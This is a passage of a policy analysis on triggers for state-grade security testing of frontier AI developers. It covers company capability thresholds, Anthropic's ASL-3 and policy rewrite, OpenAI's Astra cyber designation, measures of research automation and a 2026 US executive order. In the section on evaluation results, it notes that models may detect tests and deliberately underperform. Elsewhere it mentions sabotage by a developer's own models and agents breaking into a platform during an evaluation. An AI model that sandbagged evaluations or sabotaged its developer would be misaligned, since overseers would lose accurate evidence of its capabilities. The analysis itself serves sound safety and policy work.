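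Google DeepMind recommends the lowest security level of the three, far below what might stop a state. Its framework does not require a state-grade security test at either threshold.

The three companies also measure danger against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help for novices with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic offers a world with the best models of 2023 as an example baseline for its higher threshold, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. A government that wanted one trigger for all of them would have to choose its own baseline.

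Developers can also change what they commit to do when a threshold is crossed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not implement adequate protections in time. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic replaced this with public goals, regular risk reports and narrower commitments that depend on what competitors do. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi replies that a promise to make a good argument means little when the company decides what counts as one.

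A year earlier, Painter had already thought it quite likely that developers would want to cross their own lines because a rival had crossed them, and he hoped they would at least admit they were no longer managing the risk adequately. A company's threshold may be a useful measurement for others to adopt, but because the company can rewrite its own policy, an obligation to undergo state-grade testing would need a firmer basis.

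### Anthropic's activation of ASL-3

In May 2025, Anthropic had to act on an uncertain result from a biological evaluation. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, required ASL-3 protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These protections consisted of deployment measures to block dangerous requests and security measures to protect the model's weights from theft.

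On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the security part of ASL-3. Until then, the only insiders excluded from the threats it had to protect against were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. According to the policy's changelog, the weapons threat involved large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a widely shared method of bypassing them than through theft. Anthropic also judged that the few employees able to steal the weights did not significantly change the risk.

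On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Anthropic published a report on the attackers it had considered, the security measures it had chosen and its use of audits. One measure limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Model weights are large files, so a low limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. At an illustrative 10 megabits per second, copying one terabyte would take more than nine days.

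Acting early seems to have been sensible, because by February 2026 the company's roadmap described its most powerful models as having the ability that had been in doubt. But activating a standard does not show that every part of it works. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to those platforms. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording flagged exchanges. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The gap lasted eleven months in a system that the company had declared active. It affected the safeguards on the model, not the protection of its weights,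 but an adversarial test could look for similar gaps in that protection.

The ASL-3 case also gives a reason to doubt that the lower biological threshold should trigger state-grade testing. A model crosses it by helping people with little expertise, but a state with its own weapons scientists may gain little from the same help. Anthropic's higher threshold is closer to what such a state might want, and its SL4 recommendation is aimed at well-resourced attackers. However, the higher threshold concerns a model that can replace specialists a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit, and some states already employ them.

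### OpenAI's cyber thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

Cyber ability is a more plausible reason for a state to steal a model, because an intelligence service could use the model in its own operations. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that a developer can pass quickly from one cyber threshold to the next.

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models might reach High. Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* gives results from OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system to find hidden text. The success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. By then, OpenAI's defences included tighter control over access and outgoing data, hardened infrastructure, monitoring and external red teaming.

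On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* describes the announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The company was also piloting a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity work.

Six months later, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, bases this on internal evaluations over the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI had reached the conclusion only the night before. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company responded by increasing robustness testing of its safeguards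 and security controls. This was closer to testing the defences than anything the cyber threshold required, but "robustness testing" can mean anything from an internal check to a serious outside attack.

The next measures came on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connects Astra's results with the Hugging Face incident of July, when the company's AI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models during a cyber evaluation. The results and the incident led OpenAI to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training, although Astra was not involved in the incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* lists tighter limits on network access and permissions, and stronger sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated part of a computer system. OpenAI also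 paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and began preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. A limited release of the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, began two days later.

Many of the August measures were meant to keep a model from breaking out. Some, such as limits on network traffic, would also obstruct a thief. But an OC5 operation could still bribe an employee, enter a building or tamper with equipment before its delivery to the company, and sandboxing does little to prevent these.

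If OpenAI's August announcement had triggered a state-grade test, a government team would have had 25 days before the company designated Astra Critical. The four weeks that Gekker and colleagues suggest for high-priority repairs would alone have taken longer than that, without counting the time needed to arrange the exercise and carry out the attack. If the High designation in February had been the trigger, the team would have had almost seven months, enough for a first test and some repairs but not for new buildings or hardware.

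OpenAI also had to work out its response after the alarming result. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out that the April 2025 version specified no response to Critical capabilities. Under the framework, the company had to halt further development until it had written an adequate standard. Waiting to write the standard may have been reasonable when nobody knew what a Critical model would look like, but the time needed to write it adds to the preparation time.

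### Why evaluation results are hard to read

In both cases, the company acted because it could not show that its model lacked an ability. Painter calls an argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability an "inability argument". To make one, evaluators need tasks that any dangerous model should be able to do, and must show that the model they are testing fails them even with serious help. A long list of test scores isn't enough by itself. Painter criticises companies for publishing exploratory results as though they established an upper limit on what a model can do.

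It gets harder to argue that models lack dangerous capabilities as they improve. METR built RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and gave human experts eight hours for each. By the time of Painter's talk, models were doing about as well as the humans did in their first two hours. Evaluators can spend months making difficult tasks and soon find that models pass them. They can then no longer use those tests to argue that a model is incapable, but passing may not prove that it is dangerous, since real attacks involve obstacles that a test leaves out.

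METR ran into this problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It reported values of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a law set the trigger at 40 hours, the company would go untested under the lowest value but face the government's red team under the other two. METR did not regard these figures as robust, and they measure general technical work, not biological or cyber ability. They still show that it would be unsafe to base a legal duty on one number from a test near its limit.

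A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. In an experimental OpenAI training run, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do badly. Awareness alone does not prove that the model has done either, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If security testing depends on the score, a falsely low result would leave the defences untested when the model was most dangerous.

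### Ways to act on an uncertain result

One remedy is to let uncertainty about a model's capabilities trigger the test. METR's template takes this approach, applying the required protections when a company lacks reasonably strong evidence that its model is below the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on similar grounds. The drawback is more false alarms, and a state-grade test of a harmless model wastes scarce specialists' time. But the test would still improve the company's defences, which its next model may need, whereas failing to test a dangerous model could let a state steal the weights before anyone had found the weaknesses.

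Painter describes a bargain in which sceptics can accept a commitment because it costs them nothing if they are right. A precautionary trigger, such as "we cannot rule it out", changes that bargain because sceptics may have to pay for protections simply because the tests are poor. He notes that some frontier companies have fewer than 30 employees, and one person told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean moving the whole team from research to security. A government could reduce that burden by supplying the testers and helping with repairs.

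Another remedy is outside review of the evaluations. A company that faces an expensive, intrusive test has an incentive to read an ambiguous score as below the threshold. Painter wants technically skilled outsiders to examine how well each test stands in for the ability that the threshold describes, and he cites his colleague Luca Righetti's examination of OpenAI's biological evaluations as an example. METR's template goes further and gives a company committee and a third-party organisation the final decision on which abilities the evidence rules out. Government testers could do the same work using classified knowledge, as the NSA's tests may allow. Reviewers can catch a badly chosen test or an overconfident conclusion, but they cannot draw a clear answer from a test that every new model passes.

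For that reason, Painter suggests triggers based on how people use a model, or on incidents. Regulators might ask how much of a company's research its models do, or whether anyone has used a model in a serious attack. Anthropic's policy already has a usage-based condition for a different danger, sabotage by its own models. That condition depends partly on how heavily people rely on the models and what sensitive systems the models can reach. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) provides evidence of incidents, describing cyber operations that the company found and disrupted over six months in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals used Claude.

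Evidence from real incidents avoids some problems with artificial tests, since the model has already done the work. It also shows that some groups with suspected state backing find the models useful. But using a model through an ordinary account is much easier than stealing it, so this does not prove that they would mount a top-priority operation to steal one. Incident evidence also tends to come late, because the attackers must act, the developer must notice, and someone must work out what the model contributed. An incident trigger is therefore better suited to catching a danger that evaluations missed than to providing the first warning.

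### Testing before training ends

Even a perfect test of a finished model may come too late, because the weights already exist on the developer's computers. If the capability evaluators find is what makes those weights a top-priority target for theft, then at best, the developer learns of the risk just as it begins. Delaying the release does not protect the developer's own copy.

Developers can gain time by testing during training. They can test checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model saved regularly, for early signs of a dangerous capability. They can also use scaling laws, which relate performance to training compute, to estimate how a larger model will do. METR's template requires a company to argue before each major increase in scale that the next model will not cross a threshold without the necessary protections. A third party must approve that argument, and the required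 security must be in place before the company develops a model that reaches the threshold.

How much warning this gives depends partly on the gap between evaluations. METR's template calls for a full evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in method, and at least every six months. Anthropic uses ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an example elsewhere in its policy. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes

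ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months,

so the six-month limit applies first. At 81-fold growth, the fourfold increase would take less than four months. An ability could emerge just after one evaluation and go unnoticed until the next, and that delay would come directly out of the warning time. Frequent testing has its own cost. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened one of its intervals from three months to six because constant testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

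Results from a checkpoint are also less certain. Later training may add the ability the evaluators were testing for, and a small change in tools or instructions can raise a model's performance after training ends. A developer can allow for this with a safety buffer, a margin below the dangerous level, but Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold buffer in 2024 because the science could not support a precise figure. A checkpoint is also a set of weights, which a thief could steal and continue training.

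The greatest advantage of getting a result during training is that the developer can still stop. If the developer pauses when a checkpoint approaches a cyber threshold, the more dangerous weights do not yet exist, and a government team could use the pause to attack the defences and check the repairs. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept such a delay, at least for a few weeks. But a state-grade test and the repairs that follow could take much longer, while competitors continue to train.

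## Automation of AI research as the trigger

If AI systems take over the research that produces better AI, several dangerous abilities could arrive close together and sooner than a developer had planned, whereas a biological or cyber evaluation tests for one kind of harm. None of the three leading developers' policies makes research automation a trigger for nation-state-grade security testing, but their provisions on it come closest to recommending protection against states.

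### The case for this trigger

Painter points out that once models can improve themselves, it becomes very difficult for a developer to rule out other dangerous capabilities, because nobody can confidently say where the improvement will stop. The developer may then need security against states. Painter recalls that the first safety policies left out research automation, and that some instead addressed the risk of models spreading themselves across the internet. Companies now rarely ask him why they should test for research automation.

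Stealing an automated AI researcher would also have wider consequences than stealing a model that is good at biology, because the thief could use it to help build its successor. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, gives this as its reason for recommending exceptional security. A thief with enough computers might soon develop AI with abilities far more dangerous than the others the policy covers.

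Suppose a developer is a year ahead of a rival, and its model doubles the developer's pace of progress. A year later, its lead is two years of work at the rival's pace. If the rival steals the model at the start and has the computers to use it, the lead largely disappears and both continue at the faster pace. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, argues that a developer in this position could not prioritize safety without being overtaken.

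In the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues name "an AI lab approaching fully automated AI R&D" as a primary use case for SL5. They expect such a company to get a growing share of a model's value from using it for its own research, and less from selling access. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's remark that AI might be one or two years from building its next generation by itself. A state would want to obtain such a model or keep a rival from having it, so the draft covers sabotage as well as theft. The draft is a security standard and does not order a test, but a red team working from it would have to attempt both theft and sabotage.

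Theft may matter less in the early stages of automation. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it said the danger at its lower research threshold was generally sabotage by the AI systems, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights. Google expects early acceleration to come from models built into a company's tools and working methods, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief, though a thief might also take the tools and research ideas.

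### Thresholds in the policies now in force

The table gives the research thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and version 3.1 of Google's framework, which replaced version 3.0 in April 2026.

| Developer and threshold | Condition | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five; or AI progress runs at "double the rate", plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation for the whole industry |
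| OpenAI: High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The security controls that apply to other High models |
| OpenAI: Critical | "a superhuman research-scientist agent"; or a new generation of model "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months | No standard yet written |
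| Google: acceleration | The model "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Roughly SL3 |
| Google: automation | The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Roughly SL4, provided that the whole field adopts it |

Anthropic looks for a doubling of progress, OpenAI for a fivefold speed-up, and Google gives no number. The gap between two and five is larger than it looks, because research also depends on computers. AI Lab Watch estimates that AI systems which made a company's staff ten times faster would multiply its overall progress only about threefold. If *L* is the speed-up in research labour and *S* the speed-up in progress, a simple formula that fits this estimate is:

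*S* = *L*^0.48

Doubling progress would then take a roughly fourfold speed-up in labour, and a fivefold gain would take a speed-up of about 29 times. These figures extrapolate far from one rough estimate, but they suggest a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far short of OpenAI's speed test for Critical.

Google's policy comes closest to calling for tests of a developer's defences. Its recommended baseline for dangerous models, "Security Level 2+", lists red teaming that simulates well-resourced attackers as an example measure, and its higher levels may build on that baseline. Google also reports that its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing. But Google explains in a footnote that it adopts the goals of RAND's levels and not their concrete measures, so its SL4 recommendation need not include the red teamers that RAND specifies. Google may also accept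 weaker security than it recommends, for example if its protection matches what other companies give to similar models. The policy does not require a government team or a simulated OC5 operation.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Before February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", according to ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. It would cross the higher one by dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute. At the higher threshold, Anthropic promised an ASL-4 standard that "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", as quoted by AI Lab Watch. The company had not yet worked out what the standard would contain.

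Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower, entry-level threshold. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy. The current version has a single, much higher threshold, which requires AI to replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of progress.

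The promise to stop states from stealing model weights became a recommendation to the industry. It says a developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing its weights. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4. The recommendation also covers insiders with the greatest access, up to the chief executive. Developers that belong to a credible common safety regime would not have to treat one another as potential thieves.

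Anthropic plans to carry out "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and it reported in April that it had launched these projects. It also plans to log all important AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, examine its models for dangerous goals, and improve its red teaming of the safeguards on their use. These measures may make theft harder, but the company does not promise any particular result against a state or any state-grade test.

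The company had concluded that it might not be able to meet its higher standards alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of its announcement, cites RAND's warning that developers would need national-security help against states. AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review* adds that the company had originally expected governments to recognise the danger and cooperate as AI advanced. The company's conclusion supports government testing, since a company that cannot stop a state by itself has more use for outside help.

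Anthropic keeps some firmer commitments, but they depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads the field with a model that crosses the research threshold, Anthropic will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are well protected, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Neither commitment applies if rivals are close behind and poorly protected. A close race is probably the most likely of these situations, and a state would then have several similar models to steal.

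### What the measurements show

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads" while people supervise, a level Anthropic labels AL4. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

Anthropic's policy threshold depends on a different measurement, which compares the growth of AI capabilities with both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly to research, over at least three generations of models. If the pace of progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, the company must judge whether automation, rather than extra staff or computers, could plausibly explain much of the increase. By September 2026, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling.

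The two results are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the same research would take 74% as long, or be 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. By the formula above, that would speed up overall progress by only about 15%. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the effect may be larger, but a large rise in the index doesn't imply a doubling of progress.

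OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

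OpenAI also estimates that its agents do three days of work for every day that its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If a day of agent work were as useful as a day of human work, agents would quadruple OpenAI's research labour, and the same formula would give an overall speed-up of about 1.9, close to Anthropic's doubling. But agents can run many experiments that nobody would have paid a person to do, so counting days probably overstates the gain. OpenAI maintains that "Fully autonomous RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems) "is not happening today" (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*).

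In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and other outside researchers tested whether agents can produce research that experts accept. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two case studies cannot show how often agents fail, and developers have since released stronger models. But the studies do show why a company might truthfully report a great deal of automated work while its agents still cannot replace its researchers.

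Whether a legal trigger had been met in a given month could therefore depend on the measure it used. If the trigger had been AI leading a quarter of research work, Anthropic would have met it by August, but it would not have met one that required progress to double. Evidence from Kirgis and colleagues suggests that full replacement of researchers is further off still. The companies' measures also cannot be converted into one another, because a task that Claude leads, a day of agent work and a completed intern-level project are different units.

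### Choosing a line in a gradual change

Research automation has no obvious starting point. Models first help with code, then run experiments, and may eventually choose which experiments are worth running. Any threshold a regulator sets will therefore be somewhat arbitrary. Gradual change can still be fast, and the time a government team would have between two thresholds depends on the pattern of growth. If the share of work that Claude leads rose by a constant percentage each month from February to August, it took less than eight weeks to go from 10% to 26%. If it rose by a constant number of percentage points, it took nearly four months.

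Some of the policies' conditions can also be met only after the capability has been in use for some time. OpenAI labels its fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator, since the company must sustain it for several months before the model counts as Critical. By then, someone who had stolen the model could have been using the same capability for months. OpenAI's alternative condition, a superhuman research agent, is meant as a leading indicator, but a developer would need a convincing test of superhuman research. Anthropic avoids part of the delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

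Anthropic has clarified its condition twice. In April 2026, it specified that the pace of AI progress must double, and that a doubling of researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed, leaving the total pace unchanged. It also acknowledged that the threshold, which is meant to detect the onset of runaway improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

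That choice makes sense for predicting an acceleration, but it is a poor way to judge the risk from theft. Suppose progress from ordinary sources falls by half and automation doubles what remains. The total pace hasn't changed, so the developer doesn't cross the threshold, but a rival that stole the model could still double its own output. A regulator setting a security trigger would do better to estimate how much slower the developer would be without its models.

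Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that require less demanding protections. Such thresholds suit security testing well, since automation of a modest share of AI research could prompt a government to agree terms with a developer and examine its designs, before stronger evidence justified a full test attack on the developer's defences.

### Companies measuring their own progress

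All the large-scale measurements come from the companies whose progress they describe. Google reasonably argues that its own experience should show what its models can contribute to AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into that research than it does. In biology or hacking, outsiders might work harder than the developer to get dangerous results from a model. The developer also has the records of staff time, computing and completed projects that an outsider would need.

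As with evaluation scores, a company facing a costly test would have reason to understate its figures, although it might also want to exaggerate them to attract investors or researchers. To understate them, it could move tasks between categories or argue that a person had led the work. Anthropic uses its own model as the rater, which could introduce errors, particularly if the model tends to overrate work like its own.

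OpenAI has proposed common measures of progress towards self-improvement, and human-oversight rules that would prompt an immediate review. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that each country would decide whether to write the standards into law, and that OpenAI does not intend them as licensing or compulsory testing before release. The standards could make companies' figures comparable, but would not by themselves trigger a security test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, goes further. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that he thinks voluntary policies may eventually have to become widely mandated standards, perhaps involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

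Auditors could check the company's ratings against samples of research work, or repeat some projects without AI help to see how much longer they take. Amodei has called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supports the idea. But InfoCom notes that the industry has not agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation. Until it agrees on them, a regulator would need its own access to the records.

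### Use inside the company before release

A developer can use a research model internally long before releasing it. If the model speeds up the next training run, it may be worth stealing as soon as internal use begins. A trigger tied to release could then come months late, or never come if the company doesn't release the model. OpenAI gave "rapid progress in our internal research" as one reason for strengthening its safeguards in August 2026, before Astra's release.

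Google's policy only partly addresses this problem. It recommends security for further development as well as for release, and requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses once a model reaches a research threshold. But Google commits to a full assessment only before a new frontier model's first external deployment. It also checks unfinished versions and sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that might reach a capability threshold before the next assessment. Whether these measures give enough notice depends on how much internal work the model does between assessments.

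Anthropic's reporting rules are better suited to models used internally. Its regular Risk Reports must cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater research or sabotage risks than the models it has already analysed. A testing trigger could start from that decision, but would have to require prompt, confidential notice to the government. A thief could copy the weights during a 30-day wait for publication, and a state might learn from the published analysis which company to target.

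### AI Lab Watch's criticism and the companies' answers

AI Lab Watch, writing while Anthropic's 2025 policy was still in force, argued that the companies planned for only SL3 or SL4 when their models greatly accelerate research, and that SL5 would be appropriate. It also doubted that they would achieve even what they had written down. Anthropic had promised to stop states from stealing its weights but had published no plan for doing so, which AI Lab Watch considered hardly better than "trust us". OpenAI had not written its Critical security standard, and Google had given no details that would make its recommendations credible.

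The blog criticizes companies for not preparing to switch on SL5 later, while accepting that they did not need it at the time. It estimates that getting ready would take at least a couple of years. Its view of the costs and delays comes from conversations with security specialists and, by its own admission, not from detailed knowledge. The SL5 Task Force independently treats early preparation as essential, which makes the criticism about preparation more convincing.

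The companies mainly answer that one developer cannot solve the problem alone. Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its commitment to pause. Google emphasises that the whole field must adopt SL4 for automated research. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would have to announce the change and remain better protected than the competitor.

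AI Lab Watch largely accepts that strong security requires coordination, because SL5 would slow a company down. It asks companies to state what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fall short. Anthropic's rewrite partly does this by setting its industry recommendation beside its own plan, although it recommends SL4. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 Task Force's work, though Thiergart and colleagues caution that being thanked in the draft does not imply endorsement. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so it could supply the missing standard.

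State-grade testing could make coordination between AI companies easier. AI Lab Watch observes that a company cannot easily prove how secure it is, so its rivals will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. Anthropic's promise to match well-protected competitors also depends on strong evidence about their protections. If one government team ran test attacks on every company that had crossed a research threshold, it could tell each company whether the others had met the same standard, without revealing how any break-in worked.

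## Designation by a national-security agency as the trigger

Developers can measure what their models do, but they know little about what foreign spies want. An intelligence agency may know something about both, which is the main reason to let it decide when nation-state-grade security testing should start. The United States has had a designation procedure since June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It provides for tests of a model's hacking ability but does not require any test of the developer's defences.

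### What an intelligence agency can know

Training compute, evaluation scores and research speed are only indirect guides to when a state would make stealing a model's weights a top priority. The National Security Agency (NSA) might get more direct evidence, for example by learning that a foreign intelligence service had assigned staff to target a particular company. But the NSA could also miss a plot, because states take the most care to hide the operations they value most, so a lack of intelligence about one would not show that a company was safe.

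The NSA also has some experience of a model's value for espionage. DiMolfetta, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the agency is experimentally using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of US military networks and to assess how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A foreign intelligence service would probably want a stolen copy for similar work.

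Secret tests have advantages too. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but explains that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Developers also can't train a model on tasks they have never seen, so a high score is less likely to reflect training on the test.

An agency can also respond to a danger that no published threshold covers. For example, a model that could break important codes might be a prime target for theft even if it was trained with an unremarkable amount of compute. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* describes such a response from December 2026. AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in use. The NSA and two other agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies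 and found no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies' statement credits the companies with disclosing the discoveries, so the agencies still relied on the companies' cooperation despite having secret expertise.

### What Executive Order 14409 orders

Mythos prompted much of the concern behind the order. In April, a preview version found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft of the order asked for access to such models 90 days before release. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing in May, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The version he signed on 2 June asks for access 30 days before release.

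Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the procedure:

1. Several agencies have 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The NSA Director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and other officials.
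3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials help to choose those partners.

The section ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

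Section 3 uses the words "cybersecurity" and "insider-risk" only as conditions on the government's access to the model. The order's opening policy statement mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but section 3 contains no measure for checking whether someone could steal the weights.

The order also leaves open what "access" means. DiMolfetta notes that the NSA could use a model through the company's service or run a version inside a government system. If a developer hands over the weights, they could be stolen from the government as well as from the developer. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

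A companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, comes closer to providing for tests of developers' defences. Trump issued it on 5 June, and it directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several senior officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing, which might mean anything from a routine check to a simulated state attack. The memorandum refers to "willing" companies, which suggests that participation is voluntary, but it may still give the NSA enough authority to offer a developer a state-grade test. Bills in Congress would give the Center a role in protecting developers.

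### The framework and later changes

The White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported an official's confirmation but gave no details of the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it.

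*Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, tportal's Croatian account of reporting by the US outlet Axios, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the draft. The criteria for deciding which models are covered would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models. This exemption matters little for theft because anyone can already download those models' weights.

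The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), also relying on Axios, adds that reviewers would examine models in secure environments and that company employees would face limits on using them during the 30 days. If that second-hand account is right, the review could reduce the number of insiders able to access a new model, but it would not test whether an outsider could get in.

In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". DiMolfetta points out that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that any company had supplied an unreleased model. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan,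 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups also asked for its publication. The White House had still not released the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the unresolved questions.

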